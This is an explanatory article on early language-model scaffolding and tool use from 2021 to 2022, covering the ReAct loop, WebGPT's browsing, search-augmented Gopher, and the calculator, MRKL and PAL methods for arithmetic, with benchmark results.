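# Early tool use and scaffolding for language models, 2021–2022

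## What changes when a program is built around a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and predicts how it continues. It does nothing else, and it keeps no record of the text it has processed. In 2021 and 2022 researchers, many of them at Google and OpenAI, wrote ordinary computer programs around such models and found that the combination could do much more than the model alone. The program assembles the model's input, reads its output, runs other software when the output contains a command for it, and determines when to stop. People now call such a program a scaffold or, since 2025, often a harness, and they call the other software tools. A tool may be a search engine, a Python interpreter or the controller of a robot arm.

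### What GPT-3 could not do alone

In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the numbers set during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could take on new tasks with no further training. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples into the input, such as English sentences with their French translations, and then adds another English sentence. The most likely continuation is its French translation. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the weights, and a model put to a new use with its weights unchanged is called a frozen model. The older method, fine-tuning, changes the weights by continuing the training on examples of the task, typically thousands or more.

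A model's context is the text it receives in one call. GPT-3's context could hold 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 1,400 words at the GPT-3 paper's average of 0.7 words per token.

GPT-3 could not look anything up. The crawled web pages in its training data dated from 2016 to 2019, so it had no source for later events. Its recall of older facts was uneven. With worked examples in the input, it correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia collection, but only 29.9% of those in Natural Questions, which tend to require finer detail from Wikipedia.

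GPT-3 also quickly became less accurate at addition as the numbers got longer. Brown and colleagues tested it on 2,000 random sums of each length. It got every two-digit sum right and 80.2% of the three-digit sums, but only about a quarter of the four-digit sums and a tenth of the five-digit ones. The wrong answers often looked like sums with the carry left out, a mistake that a pocket calculator doesn't make.

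A language model could read only a limited amount of text, its context, in one call. Longer documents had to be cut to fit, and a second call included nothing from the first unless someone pasted the earlier text back in.

GPT-3 could not act. It could produce the sentence "I have booked the table" without booking one. Brown and colleagues saw this as a limit of the whole approach and suggested that a useful assistant might need to take actions toward a goal rather than only make predictions. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the robot system SayCan, gave an example in which someone tells a language model about a spilled drink and it suggests trying a vacuum cleaner. The suggestion is reasonable as text but useless to a robot in a room with no vacuum cleaner, and the model's input has no information about what the room contains.

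### One question, step by step

A scaffold deals with these gaps by calling the model repeatedly and changing the input between calls. For example, answering "How old was the author of Frankenstein when she died?" requires finding her dates of birth and death, then calculating her age. Suppose the program offers a search tool, which returns the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article, and an age tool, which counts the full years between two dates.

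1. The program builds the input. It joins a short list of the available commands, a few worked examples and the question, so that the input ends: `Question: How old was the author of Frankenstein when she died? Command:`
2. It calls the model. The worked examples make a command the likeliest continuation, and the model outputs `SEARCH author of Frankenstein`.
3. It parses the output, which means that it checks the text against the commands it can carry out. Here it finds the command `SEARCH` and the query `author of Frankenstein`.
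4. It runs the tool. The encyclopedia returns `Mary Shelley (30 August 1797 – 1 February 1851) was an English novelist.`
5. It appends this returned text, the observation, to the input, which now ends: `Command: SEARCH author of Frankenstein. Observation: Mary Shelley (30 August 1797 – 1 February 1851) was an English novelist. Command:`
6. It repeats or stops. There is no final answer yet, so the program calls the model again with the longer input. The model outputs `AGE 30 August 1797 to 1 February 1851`, the program runs the age tool, and the input grows by `Observation: 53`. At the third call the model outputs `FINISH 53`. The program recognises the stop command and passes 53 to the user.

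Subtracting the years would have given 54, one too many, because Shelley died before her birthday. The age tool prevents that error. The model produced only three short pieces of text and never accessed the encyclopedia itself. Each call was connected to the next only by the text that the program copied into the input. The program must also cut the output off where the command ends, because the model will otherwise go on to write its own observation, which could include an invented birth date that looks just like a real one.

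The example follows the pattern of Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, whose program accepted commands to search Wikipedia, to look up a phrase on the page and to finish. They also wrote the loop down formally. At step *t* the context is

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

the list of all observations *o* and actions *a* so far, and the model supplies the next action *a*ₜ given *c*ₜ. The pattern has lasted: *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on industrial 3D printing, describes the same cycle in the same symbols.

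Some scaffolds don't keep the whole history. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a web-browsing system that started each model call with a fresh context. The program wrote a summary of the current state into that context, which included the question and the visible part of the web page. The model could not see anything the summary left out. This approach saves space in a small context, but it makes the program's author responsible for choosing what the model has to work with. The program also needs rules for handling bad output and endless loops. In WebGPT, an invalid command had no effect but still counted toward the maximum number of actions.

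A language model only outputs text, whatever the tool does. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), a survey of this work, points out that a model can write Python code to solve a sum or to move a robot arm, and that the two pieces of code look much alike. Whether the code changes anything in the world depends on the program that runs it.

### Forerunners

The idea of surrounding a statistical system with other programs predates GPT-3. IBM's DeepQA, the software of the Watson computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, ran many separate programs that searched stored text, proposed answers and scored the evidence for each. It then combined the scores to pick one answer, with no large language model at its centre.

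Two systems of 2020 brought search and language models together, and they did so through training. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a retriever, the part that picks documents from a large collection, along with the language model itself. For an input *x* (a sentence with a word blanked out, or a question) and an output *y* (the missing word, or the answer), the system sums over possible documents *z*:

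*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) · *p*(*z* | *x*).

The last factor is the retriever's probability of choosing document *z*, and the one before it is the model's probability of the right output given that document. Training raises a document's relevance score exactly when *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) is greater than *p*(*y* | *x*), that is, when the document helps more than the retriever's average choice. For the blank in "the ___ at the top of the pyramid", training raises the score of a passage about the pyramidion, the capstone of a pyramid. Nobody has to label which documents are relevant. However, the numerical codes of millions of documents become outdated as the retriever changes, so the system had to recompute them every several hundred training steps.

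In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a 400-million-parameter text generator to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They trained the generator and the retriever's question encoder but kept its document encoder fixed, so the index did not have to be rebuilt during training. The common description of these systems, in which the retriever learned together with the model, is therefore accurate for REALM's pre-training but only half right for RAG. *Fine-tune the Entire RAG Architecture (including DPR retriever) for Question-Answering* (2021) still presented training all of RAG's components together as work to be done.

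On Natural Questions, RAG scored 44.5% against GPT-3's 29.9%, with a generator more than 400 times smaller. The comparison somewhat favors RAG, because Lewis and colleagues had fine-tuned it on that dataset's training questions, while GPT-3 worked from examples in its input. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored higher, with 71.2% to RAG's 68.0%. An outside library could therefore replace a great many weights on some questions, but not all.

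REALM and RAG ran one retrieval step for each input. The model could not start a second search based on the first result, an ability that the scaffolds of 2021 and 2022 added. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) traces later retrieval research through RETRO and Atlas, both from 2022, to a literature that now mostly uses retrieval at inference time to make answers more factual.

### What was frozen and what was not

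The best-known systems of 2021 and 2022 differed in how much new training they involved. WebGPT relied on heavy fine-tuning. SayCan combined trained robot skills with a language model that had not been trained for the purpose. *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) linked models for images, sound and language by passing text between them, with no new training. A common simplification is that researchers in this period only gave tools to finished models. Present usage encourages this idea, since AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, defines scaffolding as code around a model and normally leaves out fine-tuning.

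| System | Account by | What the researchers trained | What they left frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Nakano and colleagues | GPT-3 in three sizes, on about 6,000 records of people browsing; a scoring model, on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers | No language model (Bing's search was an outside service) |
| SayCan | Ahn and colleagues | The robot's skills, and the functions that estimate whether a skill will succeed | The planning model, PaLM (540 billion parameters) |
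| Socratic Models | Zeng and colleagues | Nothing | Every model in the system |
| ReAct, main results | Yao and colleagues | Nothing | PaLM (540 billion parameters) |
| ReAct, separate experiments | Yao and colleagues | PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters, on 3,000 successful runs | No language model |

These choices were partly practical. Nakano and colleagues argued that a model with only pre-training could not use their browser because it had not learned the command format, so they taught it the format with demonstrations. Yao and colleagues taught theirs with one to six worked examples in the input. Zeng and colleagues argued that fine-tuning is expensive for models above 100 billion parameters and can make a model less general. Using frozen models still took manual work, since people wrote ReAct's examples and the templates of Socratic Models by hand.

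When a frozen model does better inside a scaffold, the improvement comes from the program, the tools and the wording of the input, and anyone who can send text to the model can try the same method. WebGPT's improvement over plain GPT-3 also depended on training with 6,000 demonstrations, so a user who has only the original weights cannot reproduce it just by building the browser.

### Three sources of gain

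Even when the model is frozen, a better score can have different causes. An obvious one is that the program supplied something the model lacked, such as a fact that was not in the weights, an exact calculation, or a robot arm that can lift a sponge.

A scaffold can also make better use of what the model already contains. Brown and colleagues reported a case that involved no tools. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% when the input presented the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several examples. The examples held no information about the test passages and only made it clear that the answer was a single closing word.

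Chain-of-thought prompting gives the model worked examples that spell out intermediate reasoning, so that the model does the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised scores much more than adding a calculator did. In the figures that Mialon and colleagues collected for two OpenAI models and PaLM, chain-of-thought prompting added between 31 and 43 percentage points, and a calculator added between zero and four more.

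The remaining cause is more computation per answer. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does more when it writes a longer answer or is asked many times. Nakano and colleagues used best-of-*n* sampling, in which the program draws *n* answers and keeps the one that a scoring model ranks highest. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same fine-tuned model 68% of the time.

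These causes are hard to separate in practice. Chain-of-thought draws on knowledge in the weights, but it also uses more computation, and Mialon and colleagues left open whether the model was reasoning or whether the longer text just made the right answer more likely. With 64 attempts, WebGPT could visit many more websites, as Nakano and colleagues noted, so the extra computation also brought in extra information. The Frankenstein example mixes causes too. Wikipedia was part of GPT-3's training data, so Shelley's dates were probably in its weights in some form, and the search may have added no new information. The age tool did add an ability, and the loop made three calls where the bare question needs one. An experiment that compares only the finished system with the bare model measures the combined effect of these causes. To separate them, the experimenter has to remove parts, for instance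 by allowing the same number of calls with no search, or by supplying the same encyclopedia page with no loop.

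## How did WebGPT learn to search the web, and how much did searching help?

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to answer questions using a text-only web browser. It learned to use the browser by imitating people, and a scoring model trained on human ratings then picked its best answers. Judges preferred those answers, by a small margin, to the ones its human demonstrators wrote. Searching accounts for only part of that success, and the published experiments don't show exactly how much.

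OpenAI presented WebGPT in December 2021. Unlike REALM and RAG, WebGPT used Microsoft's Bing to find documents. Nakano and colleagues concentrated on the steps a person takes with a search engine: choosing a query, opening a result, skimming it and trying again.

### A browser made of text

The program turned each web page into plain text, and the model replied with one command at a time.

| Command | Effect |
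|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows a page of results |
| Clicked on link, with the link's number | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page, with some text | Moves to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the text as a reference, if it occurs on the page |
| Scrolled down or Scrolled up, by 1, 2 or 3 | Moves through the page |
| Top | Returns to the start of the page |
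| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Ends browsing and starts the answer |
| End: Nonsense, Controversial | Ends browsing with no answer |

Each call to the model started with no memory of earlier calls, so the program's written summary included a list of past actions as well as the question and the visible part of the page. The people who demonstrated how to use the browser saw nearly the same information, but without the list, since they could remember what they had done.

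The model browsed first and wrote its answer afterwards. When it quoted a passage while browsing, the program stored the passage with the page's title and domain. Browsing ended when the model gave an end command, used up its actions (100 in the main evaluations) or filled the space for quotations. The model then wrote its answer with only the question and the stored passages in its context, so it could no longer see anything it had read but not quoted.

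The program accepted a quotation only if the words appeared on the page, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. This ruled out invented quotations, but the model could still misstate a real one when writing its answer. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources rather than wild inventions.

Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations, such as why some words count as swear words. Because the forum's answers are also on the web, the program removed search results from Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

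### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

To teach GPT-3 the commands, OpenAI hired contractors to answer questions in a graphical version of the browser and recorded what they did. The contractors gave about 6,000 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each. In the first stage of training, called behaviour cloning, OpenAI used ordinary fine-tuning to train GPT-3 to predict the text of the command that the contractor had given in each situation.

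Cloning limits how good a model can get because it rewards imitating the demonstrators, including their mistakes, regardless of whether the answer is good. Nakano and colleagues therefore gathered about 21,500 comparisons, in which a contractor read two answers to the same question, with their references, and said which was better. Contractors did not have to research the topic themselves. They checked whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, which is much easier to judge than whether the claim is true. Even so, a comparison took about ten minutes, and two contractors agreed only 73% of the time. Based on the average time for each task, the demonstrations and comparisons add up to roughly 5,000 hours of work.

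The comparisons served to train a reward model, another modified copy of GPT-3 that reads a question and an answer with its references and outputs a single score *r*. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer a person will prefer:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. The researchers reserved about 5,500 of the comparisons only for evaluation.

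They then used the reward model in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the model browsed and answered, received the score as a reward at the end, and had its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A penalty kept it close to the cloned model, because a model trained hard against a reward model tends to produce answers that score well without being better. The second was best-of-*n*, which left the cloned model unchanged and used the score only to choose among its attempts.

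The best system used the 175-billion-parameter cloned model with best-of-64 and no reinforcement learning. A single answer could therefore take 64 browsing sessions of up to 100 actions each. OpenAI also tested two smaller versions, a 760-million-parameter model with best-of-4 and a 13-billion-parameter model with best-of-16.

### Against people and against GPT-3

On ELI5 questions that WebGPT had not trained on, judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The model and the demonstrators used the same browser and supplied references, and the judges applied the same detailed criteria as in the training comparisons. Nakano and colleagues took the result as a sign that the human comparisons were essential, because a model trained only to imitate people would not normally be preferred to them more than half the time. They acknowledged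 that imitation alone might still achieve this if the model were less erratic than the demonstrators.

Judges also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations, which Reddit answers usually lack, and gave new judges only brief instructions. The best earlier system for the dataset had won 23% of such comparisons, though it used much less computation than even the smallest WebGPT. The 69% is harder to interpret than the 56%, because the judges had trouble checking facts without references and may have recognized which answer was which from the style. Many ELI5 questions also attract only a few low-effort replies.

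TruthfulQA's short questions invite false answers that many people believe, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure excludes replies like "I have no comment", which count as true but not informative. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when its prompt encouraged caution. Every size of WebGPT beat every size of GPT-3 on both measures, though people graded WebGPT's answers and an automated measure graded GPT-3's. The best WebGPT remained below human performance.

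Some of WebGPT's failures came from material it found on the web. When asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. It sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources on TruthfulQA, perhaps because the ELI5 questions it was trained on were seldom designed to elicit false answers.

### What the browser contributed

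The researchers tested how much the training and sampling methods mattered by comparing versions of WebGPT that all had the browser. Against a single answer from the cloned model, best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons and reinforcement learning alone won 58%. Using both was little better than best-of-64 alone.

Choosing among attempts also helped far more than modest increases in data or model size. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the reward score by about 0.13 points, which by the formula above means winning about 53% of comparisons. Doubling the parameters added about 0.09 points, or 52%. Both trends are based on scores from a separate reward model rather than direct human judgement, though the model matched human preferences well in this setting.

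Nakano and colleagues do not report a test that isolates the browser's effect. Such a test would compare WebGPT with a GPT-3 model that learned from the same demonstrators' answers and had the same 64 attempts, but never saw a web page. On TruthfulQA, WebGPT was compared with plain GPT-3, which lacked the fine-tuning and the selection among many answers as well as the browser. On ELI5, it was compared with answers written by people. The missing model would have been awkward to build, because the reward model judged answers together with their references, and a model without a browser would have had none.

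The closest thing to such a test is an appendix experiment on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 of these questions twice, once with WebGPT's output in the input and once without it. Accuracy was 69.5% with the output and 58.7% without. (GPT-3's earlier 71.2% came from a different setup that used few-shot prompting.) When neither the question nor its answer overlapped with the training set, accuracy was lower, but WebGPT's output raised it by slightly more, from 39.0% to 52.4%.

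This version of WebGPT made only one attempt per question, so best-of-64 did not contribute to the gain of nearly 11 points. Retrieved facts are the most natural explanation for most of the gain. But the experiment measures the effect of adding all of WebGPT, not just the facts it retrieved. WebGPT was a second 175-billion-parameter model, trained on thousands of demonstrations, including 143 for TriviaQA questions, and it did its own computation before the final model began.

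### Search results with no new training

Three months later, *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022) provided a cleaner comparison by testing the same model with and without search. It gave Google results to Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, without changing the model's weights.

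The program sent each question to Google word for word and took the text of the top 20 pages. Many pages were too long for Gopher's context, so the program split them into six-sentence paragraphs and ranked these by how closely their wording matched the question. It then placed one paragraph in the input after 15 worked examples, each with evidence, a question and an answer, and Gopher wrote the next answer in the same pattern. In the full version, Gopher wrote four answers for each of 50 paragraphs, and the program selected one of the 200.

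To keep the comparison fair, Lazaridou and colleagues also sampled 200 answers from Gopher without search and kept the most probable one. They used Natural Questions and three other datasets: HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one document; FEVER, where the task is to judge whether a claim is true; and StrategyQA, where yes-or-no questions take several unstated steps to answer. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

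| Dataset | One answer, no search | One answer, search | 200 answers, no search | 200 answers, search | 200 answers, search, better selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.7 | 23.1 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| HotpotQA | 20.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 |
| FEVER | 44.5 | 52.2 | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 |

On Natural Questions, search added only 1.4 points when Gopher gave one answer, but 6.9 points when it gave 200. This is probably because the top paragraph often lacked the needed fact, whereas at least one of the 50 paragraphs contained it for 85% of the questions. On FEVER, by contrast, one paragraph worked as well as 50 with the basic selection method. Even with a frozen model, then, the benefit of search depends on the questions and on how many results the program can try.

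The last column uses a more elaborate way of choosing among the answers. The basic method kept the answer to which Gopher gave the highest probability, while this one also used a smaller, 7-billion-parameter Gopher to estimate, among other things, how probable the question was given the paragraph and the proposed answer. That estimate tends to be low for an answer that appears in the paragraph but doesn't fit the question. The change added another 5.7 points on Natural Questions, almost as much as the search results had. The researchers chose how to weight the different probabilities using a tenth of the examples, so the method was fitted slightly to the data.

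Selection was still far from perfect, since Gopher scored 61.7% on Natural Questions when the researchers gave it the correct passage for each question. Systems trained specifically for the dataset also did better than the prompted Gopher, and the best of them scored 51.4%.

Search could partly make up for smaller model size. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter Gopher model with search outperformed the 280-billion-parameter model without it. This did not happen on FEVER and StrategyQA. A model gains little from a retrieved fact if it can't reason from it, and the smallest models stayed near chance on both benchmarks with or without evidence.

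Search helped Gopher only slightly on recent events, even though the model's training data ended in November 2020. On 80 questions about 2021 and later, search raised accuracy from 15.8% to 22.4%, a gain of about five questions. Recent questions remained harder than older ones even with current web pages in the input. Lazaridou and colleagues suspected that outdated facts in the model's weights competed with the new ones in the text.

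Lazaridou's program could also only send Google the whole question, a limit that WebGPT's browser was built to overcome. One HotpotQA question asks how the mother of Yeshahework Yilma was related to the man who was Ethiopia's emperor from 1930 to 1974. A person would first look up the mother's name and then search for her. With Lazaridou's method, the 50 paragraphs contained the answer to HotpotQA questions only 55.5% of the time. WebGPT could run a second search based on the first, but it needed thousands of demonstrations to learn how. Later in 2022, ReAct did the same with a few worked examples.

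### Other systems that searched

WebGPT was one of several such projects. A month later, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a Google dialogue model of the same name that drafted a reply and then checked it. To check the draft, a fine-tuned stage of the same model sent queries to a toolset, which passed each one to a calculator, a translator and a search system and returned the results. In the paper's worked example, the model could send up to four queries before it had to answer. Its draft claimed that the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró, whose career was nearly over before her first solo exhibitions. The searches found no support for this, and the final reply mentioned her flower arranging instead, with a link. Known sources supported 73.2% of LaMDA's responses that made claims about the outside world. Thoppilan and colleagues found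 that people with the same search tools still did much better.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described DeepMind's GopherCite, a fine-tuned Gopher that had to back each answer with an exact quotation from a Google result. Selecting among several answers also made a large difference here. On 115 fact-seeking questions, raters found the model's first answer both plausible and well supported 50% of the time, and the best of 64 answers 80% of the time. Answers that raters judged plausible and well supported could still be false. On TruthfulQA, GopherCite gave true answers 22.4% of the time, against 31.0% for plain Gopher, partly because it almost never declined to answer. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quotation was genuine, and raters accepted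 it as support. Search in general therefore can't explain WebGPT's improvement on the same test. Nakano and colleagues credited that improvement to Bing's filtering and to their instructions to prefer reliable sources, whereas Menick and colleagues gave GopherCite documents regardless of their source.

Dialogue systems also had to decide when to search, since a question like "How are you?" doesn't require it. Meta's BlenderBot 3 made this decision before replying. A single fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model decided whether to search, wrote the query, copied out a useful passage and composed the reply (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). Meta put the chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. Its predecessor, BlenderBot 2, had already searched the internet before WebGPT appeared. DeepMind's Sparrow made the decision after drafting its replies. It wrote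 four without search and four with search results, and reward models selected the best one (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). When Sparrow showed evidence, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a version that had only a prompt and always searched.

In 2025 and 2026, web search is standard in the large commercial chat assistants, which run several queries for a difficult question and link to their sources. In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that browses for several minutes or longer and writes a report with citations. OpenAI trained it on browsing tasks with reinforcement learning, which had worked less well than best-of-64 in WebGPT.

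## Why give arithmetic and lookups to other programs?

A language model can often work out which calculation a problem calls for and then get the arithmetic wrong. A calculator does the arithmetic correctly but can't interpret the problem. Between 2021 and early 2023, researchers therefore had the model read the problem and write down the calculation, then used an ordinary program to carry it out. This removed most of the arithmetic errors but not the errors in setting up the problem.

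### Why predicting text is a poor way to add

Changing the last digit of an input can change the first digit of a sum. For example, 4,867 + 5,132 is 9,999, but 4,867 + 5,133 is 10,000. People add from right to left, so each carry is ready when they need it. A language model normally writes from left to right, so it has to write the first digit before it has written down any carries. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) compared models that wrote products in the usual order with models that wrote them backwards, and the backward ones did better on the middle digits, where carries matter most. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) tested small models on sums of 20 digits. Almost all of their failures involved at least three carries, and the wrong digits were mostly the first two.

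Arithmetic errors also depend on how the software splits long numbers into tokens. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found this effect in the leading models of its time, but no clear link between their errors and the number of carries. With one way of splitting, the mistake in a certain group of sums always fell on the fourth digit.

Multiplication is harder than addition because each digit of the answer depends on many pairs of input digits, and the carries can be large and run across several columns. According to *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), even frontier models remain unreliable at multiplying long numbers.

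Small error rates also compound over a long calculation. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gave the example of a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time. Its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

### A calculator that fills in the number

OpenAI built a calculator into its models in October 2021, in the work that introduced the GSM8K problems. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that their fine-tuned GPT-3 models often miscalculated, so they added marks to the training solutions. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) reproduces a typical line:

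`Natalia sold 48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24 clips in May.`

During training, the model learned to predict the marks like any other text. At test time, a program monitored the model's output. When the model wrote `<<48/2=`, the program evaluated 48/2 in Python and inserted 24 instead of letting the model write the answer. The model then continued from that number. If Python couldn't evaluate the expression, the program kept the model's own answer.

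The calculator could only evaluate what the model gave it. In one of the published sample solutions, two people divide $100 so that one gets four times as much as the other. The 175-billion-parameter model correctly reached 5*x* = 100, but then put 25 between the marks instead of 100/5, so the calculator returned 25. In another problem, a man spends $27,000 on books for three schools, at $500 per hundred books. A smaller model did both of its divisions correctly, but it mistook the result of the first, 27,000/500 = 54, for the number of books rather than hundreds of books, and gave each school 18 books instead of 1,800.

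In the figures Mialon and colleagues collected, a calculator improved the results of chain-of-thought prompting only slightly on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues blamed the rigid way the calculator corrected the text after the model had written it, which missed many of the calculations.

### MRKL: a router and its experts

In May 2022, the Israeli company AI21 Labs proposed a more general design in *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022). The name stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language and is pronounced "miracle". A neural-network router reads each request and passes it to one of several modules, called experts. An expert may be a language model or an ordinary program, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. An expert's output can be the final answer or go on to another expert. If no expert fits, the request goes to a general-purpose language model.

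Lookups were as important to the MRKL design as arithmetic. No model's training data contains today's exchange rate or a company's client list, but a new expert can supply them. Adding one leaves the other experts unchanged and requires retraining only the router. The LangChain framework later offered agents modelled on MRKL.

The difficult step is turning ordinary language into input for the calculator. Someone may write "I lost one ball", but a calculator needs an operation and two numbers. Karpas and colleagues tested how well a 7-billion-parameter model could extract these from questions built on templates such as "How much is 5 plus 3?" They used prompt tuning, which trains a short series of input vectors (ten in this case) and leaves the model's weights frozen. Since the calculator did the sums, every wrong answer meant that the model had passed on the wrong numbers or operation.

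After training on 40 one-digit additions, AI21's system made no errors on additions of up to nine digits, with 50 test problems for most lengths. Karpas and colleagues compared this with GPT-3's 9.3% accuracy on five-digit sums. But the tasks were very different, because GPT-3 had to add the numbers itself and AI21's model only had to copy them into a request to another program.

Changes in wording caused more errors than longer numbers did. A model trained on numerals got only 15.6% of test questions right when the numbers were spelled out, although a model trained on spelled-out numbers handled numerals almost perfectly. Models trained on single operations handled most two-step questions well, but got only 1% right on questions of the form "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?"

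Few-shot prompting was less reliable than prompt tuning. On nine-digit additions written in words, the model got 98% right after tuning but none right with ten worked examples in the input. Karpas and colleagues concluded that passing problems to an expert reliably requires training and careful testing for each expert. They left the router's choice among experts for a separate discussion, so these experiments don't measure how often it would pick the right one.

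### PAL: writing a program instead of an answer

In November 2022, Gao, Madaan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented program-aided language models in *PAL*. Their method replaced the calculator with a Python interpreter and needed no training. The input contains a few worked problems, each solved by a short Python program with no final answer given, followed by the new problem. The model continues the pattern by writing a program for the new problem.

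In one of the paper's problems, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much she has left. A program of the kind that PAL has the model write is:

```
cash = 23
bagels = 5
price_per_bagel = 3
spent = bagels * price_per_bagel
answer = cash - spent
```

The scaffold then passes the program to Python, which calculates 5 × 3 = 15 and 23 − 15 = 8 and returns 8 as the answer. The model has to write a program that multiplies the number of bagels by their $3 price and subtracts the total from $23, but it doesn't have to produce the 15 or the 8.

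Gao and colleagues reported that PAL led by 15 points on the GSM8K problems. PAL solved 72.0% using Codex, a GPT-3 descendant that OpenAI trained on computer code, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 56.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. But Codex with chain-of-thought prompting solved 65.6%, so more than half of the lead came from using Codex, and PAL added 6.4 points. When both methods sampled 40 answers from Codex and took a majority vote, PAL's lead shrank to 2.4 points, with 80.4% against 78.0%.

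About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which leaves little room for arithmetic errors. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell to 23.1%, while PAL still solved 61.2% of the problems. In 16 of the 25 cases they read, the chain-of-thought text was nearly identical for the easy and hard versions, so the model had usually planned the same steps but got the arithmetic wrong.

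Most of GSM-Hard's reference answers came from PAL. Where PAL had solved the original problem, the researchers put the large number into its program and took the output as correct. They checked 25 of these programs by hand and found no faults, but the method may favour PAL somewhat. The large numbers also made some problems absurd. In one, a rink holds 75 cars, more than nine million of them red, and the solver must find the number of yellow cars.

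PAL changed both the format of the reasoning and what did the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by varying what Codex wrote and whether Python ran it.

| What Codex wrote | What did the arithmetic | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | Codex | 19.7% |
| Chain-of-thought in English | Codex | 65.6% |
| A PAL program, then its own answer | Codex | 23.2% |
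| A one-line Python expression | Python | 47.8% |
| A program with single-letter variable names | Python | 59.0% |
| The same, with English comments | Python | 69.0% |
| A full PAL program | Python | 72.0% |

Without the interpreter, the score fell to 23.2%, which Gao and colleagues took as evidence that the interpreter, and not just the code format, was responsible for the gain. But this score understates how well Codex could calculate when it wrote out its steps. A chain of thought states each intermediate result, while a PAL program contains an expression such as `bagels * price_per_bagel` without its value, 15. Codex therefore had to work out all the unstated values at once when it gave the answer.

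The other rows show that an interpreter alone was not enough either. One-line expressions scored well below ordinary chain-of-thought, even though Python evaluated them exactly. Replacing names like `price_per_bagel` with single letters lowered the score by about 13 points, although the names make no difference to Python, and adding English comments recovered most of the loss. The model evidently needed the words to keep track of what each number stood for.

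PAL also depended on the model's ability to write code. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI text model, PAL solved 8.6% of GSM8K, while chain-of-thought solved 26.5%. With the next version, text-davinci-002, PAL solved 65.8% and chain-of-thought 46.9%.

The tasks also included counting objects. In one example, the model has to count the vegetables in a list that includes a chair, two potatoes and a cauliflower. The model picks out the vegetables and writes down the number of each, and Python adds them up. PAL raised accuracy on this task from 73.0% to 96.7%.

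### Program of Thoughts

Program of Thoughts came out shortly after PAL and used almost the same method. With Codex it scored 71.6% on GSM8K, about the same as PAL. Chen and colleagues also gave the model SymPy, a Python algebra library, so that it could write an equation with an unknown interest rate and have the library solve it.

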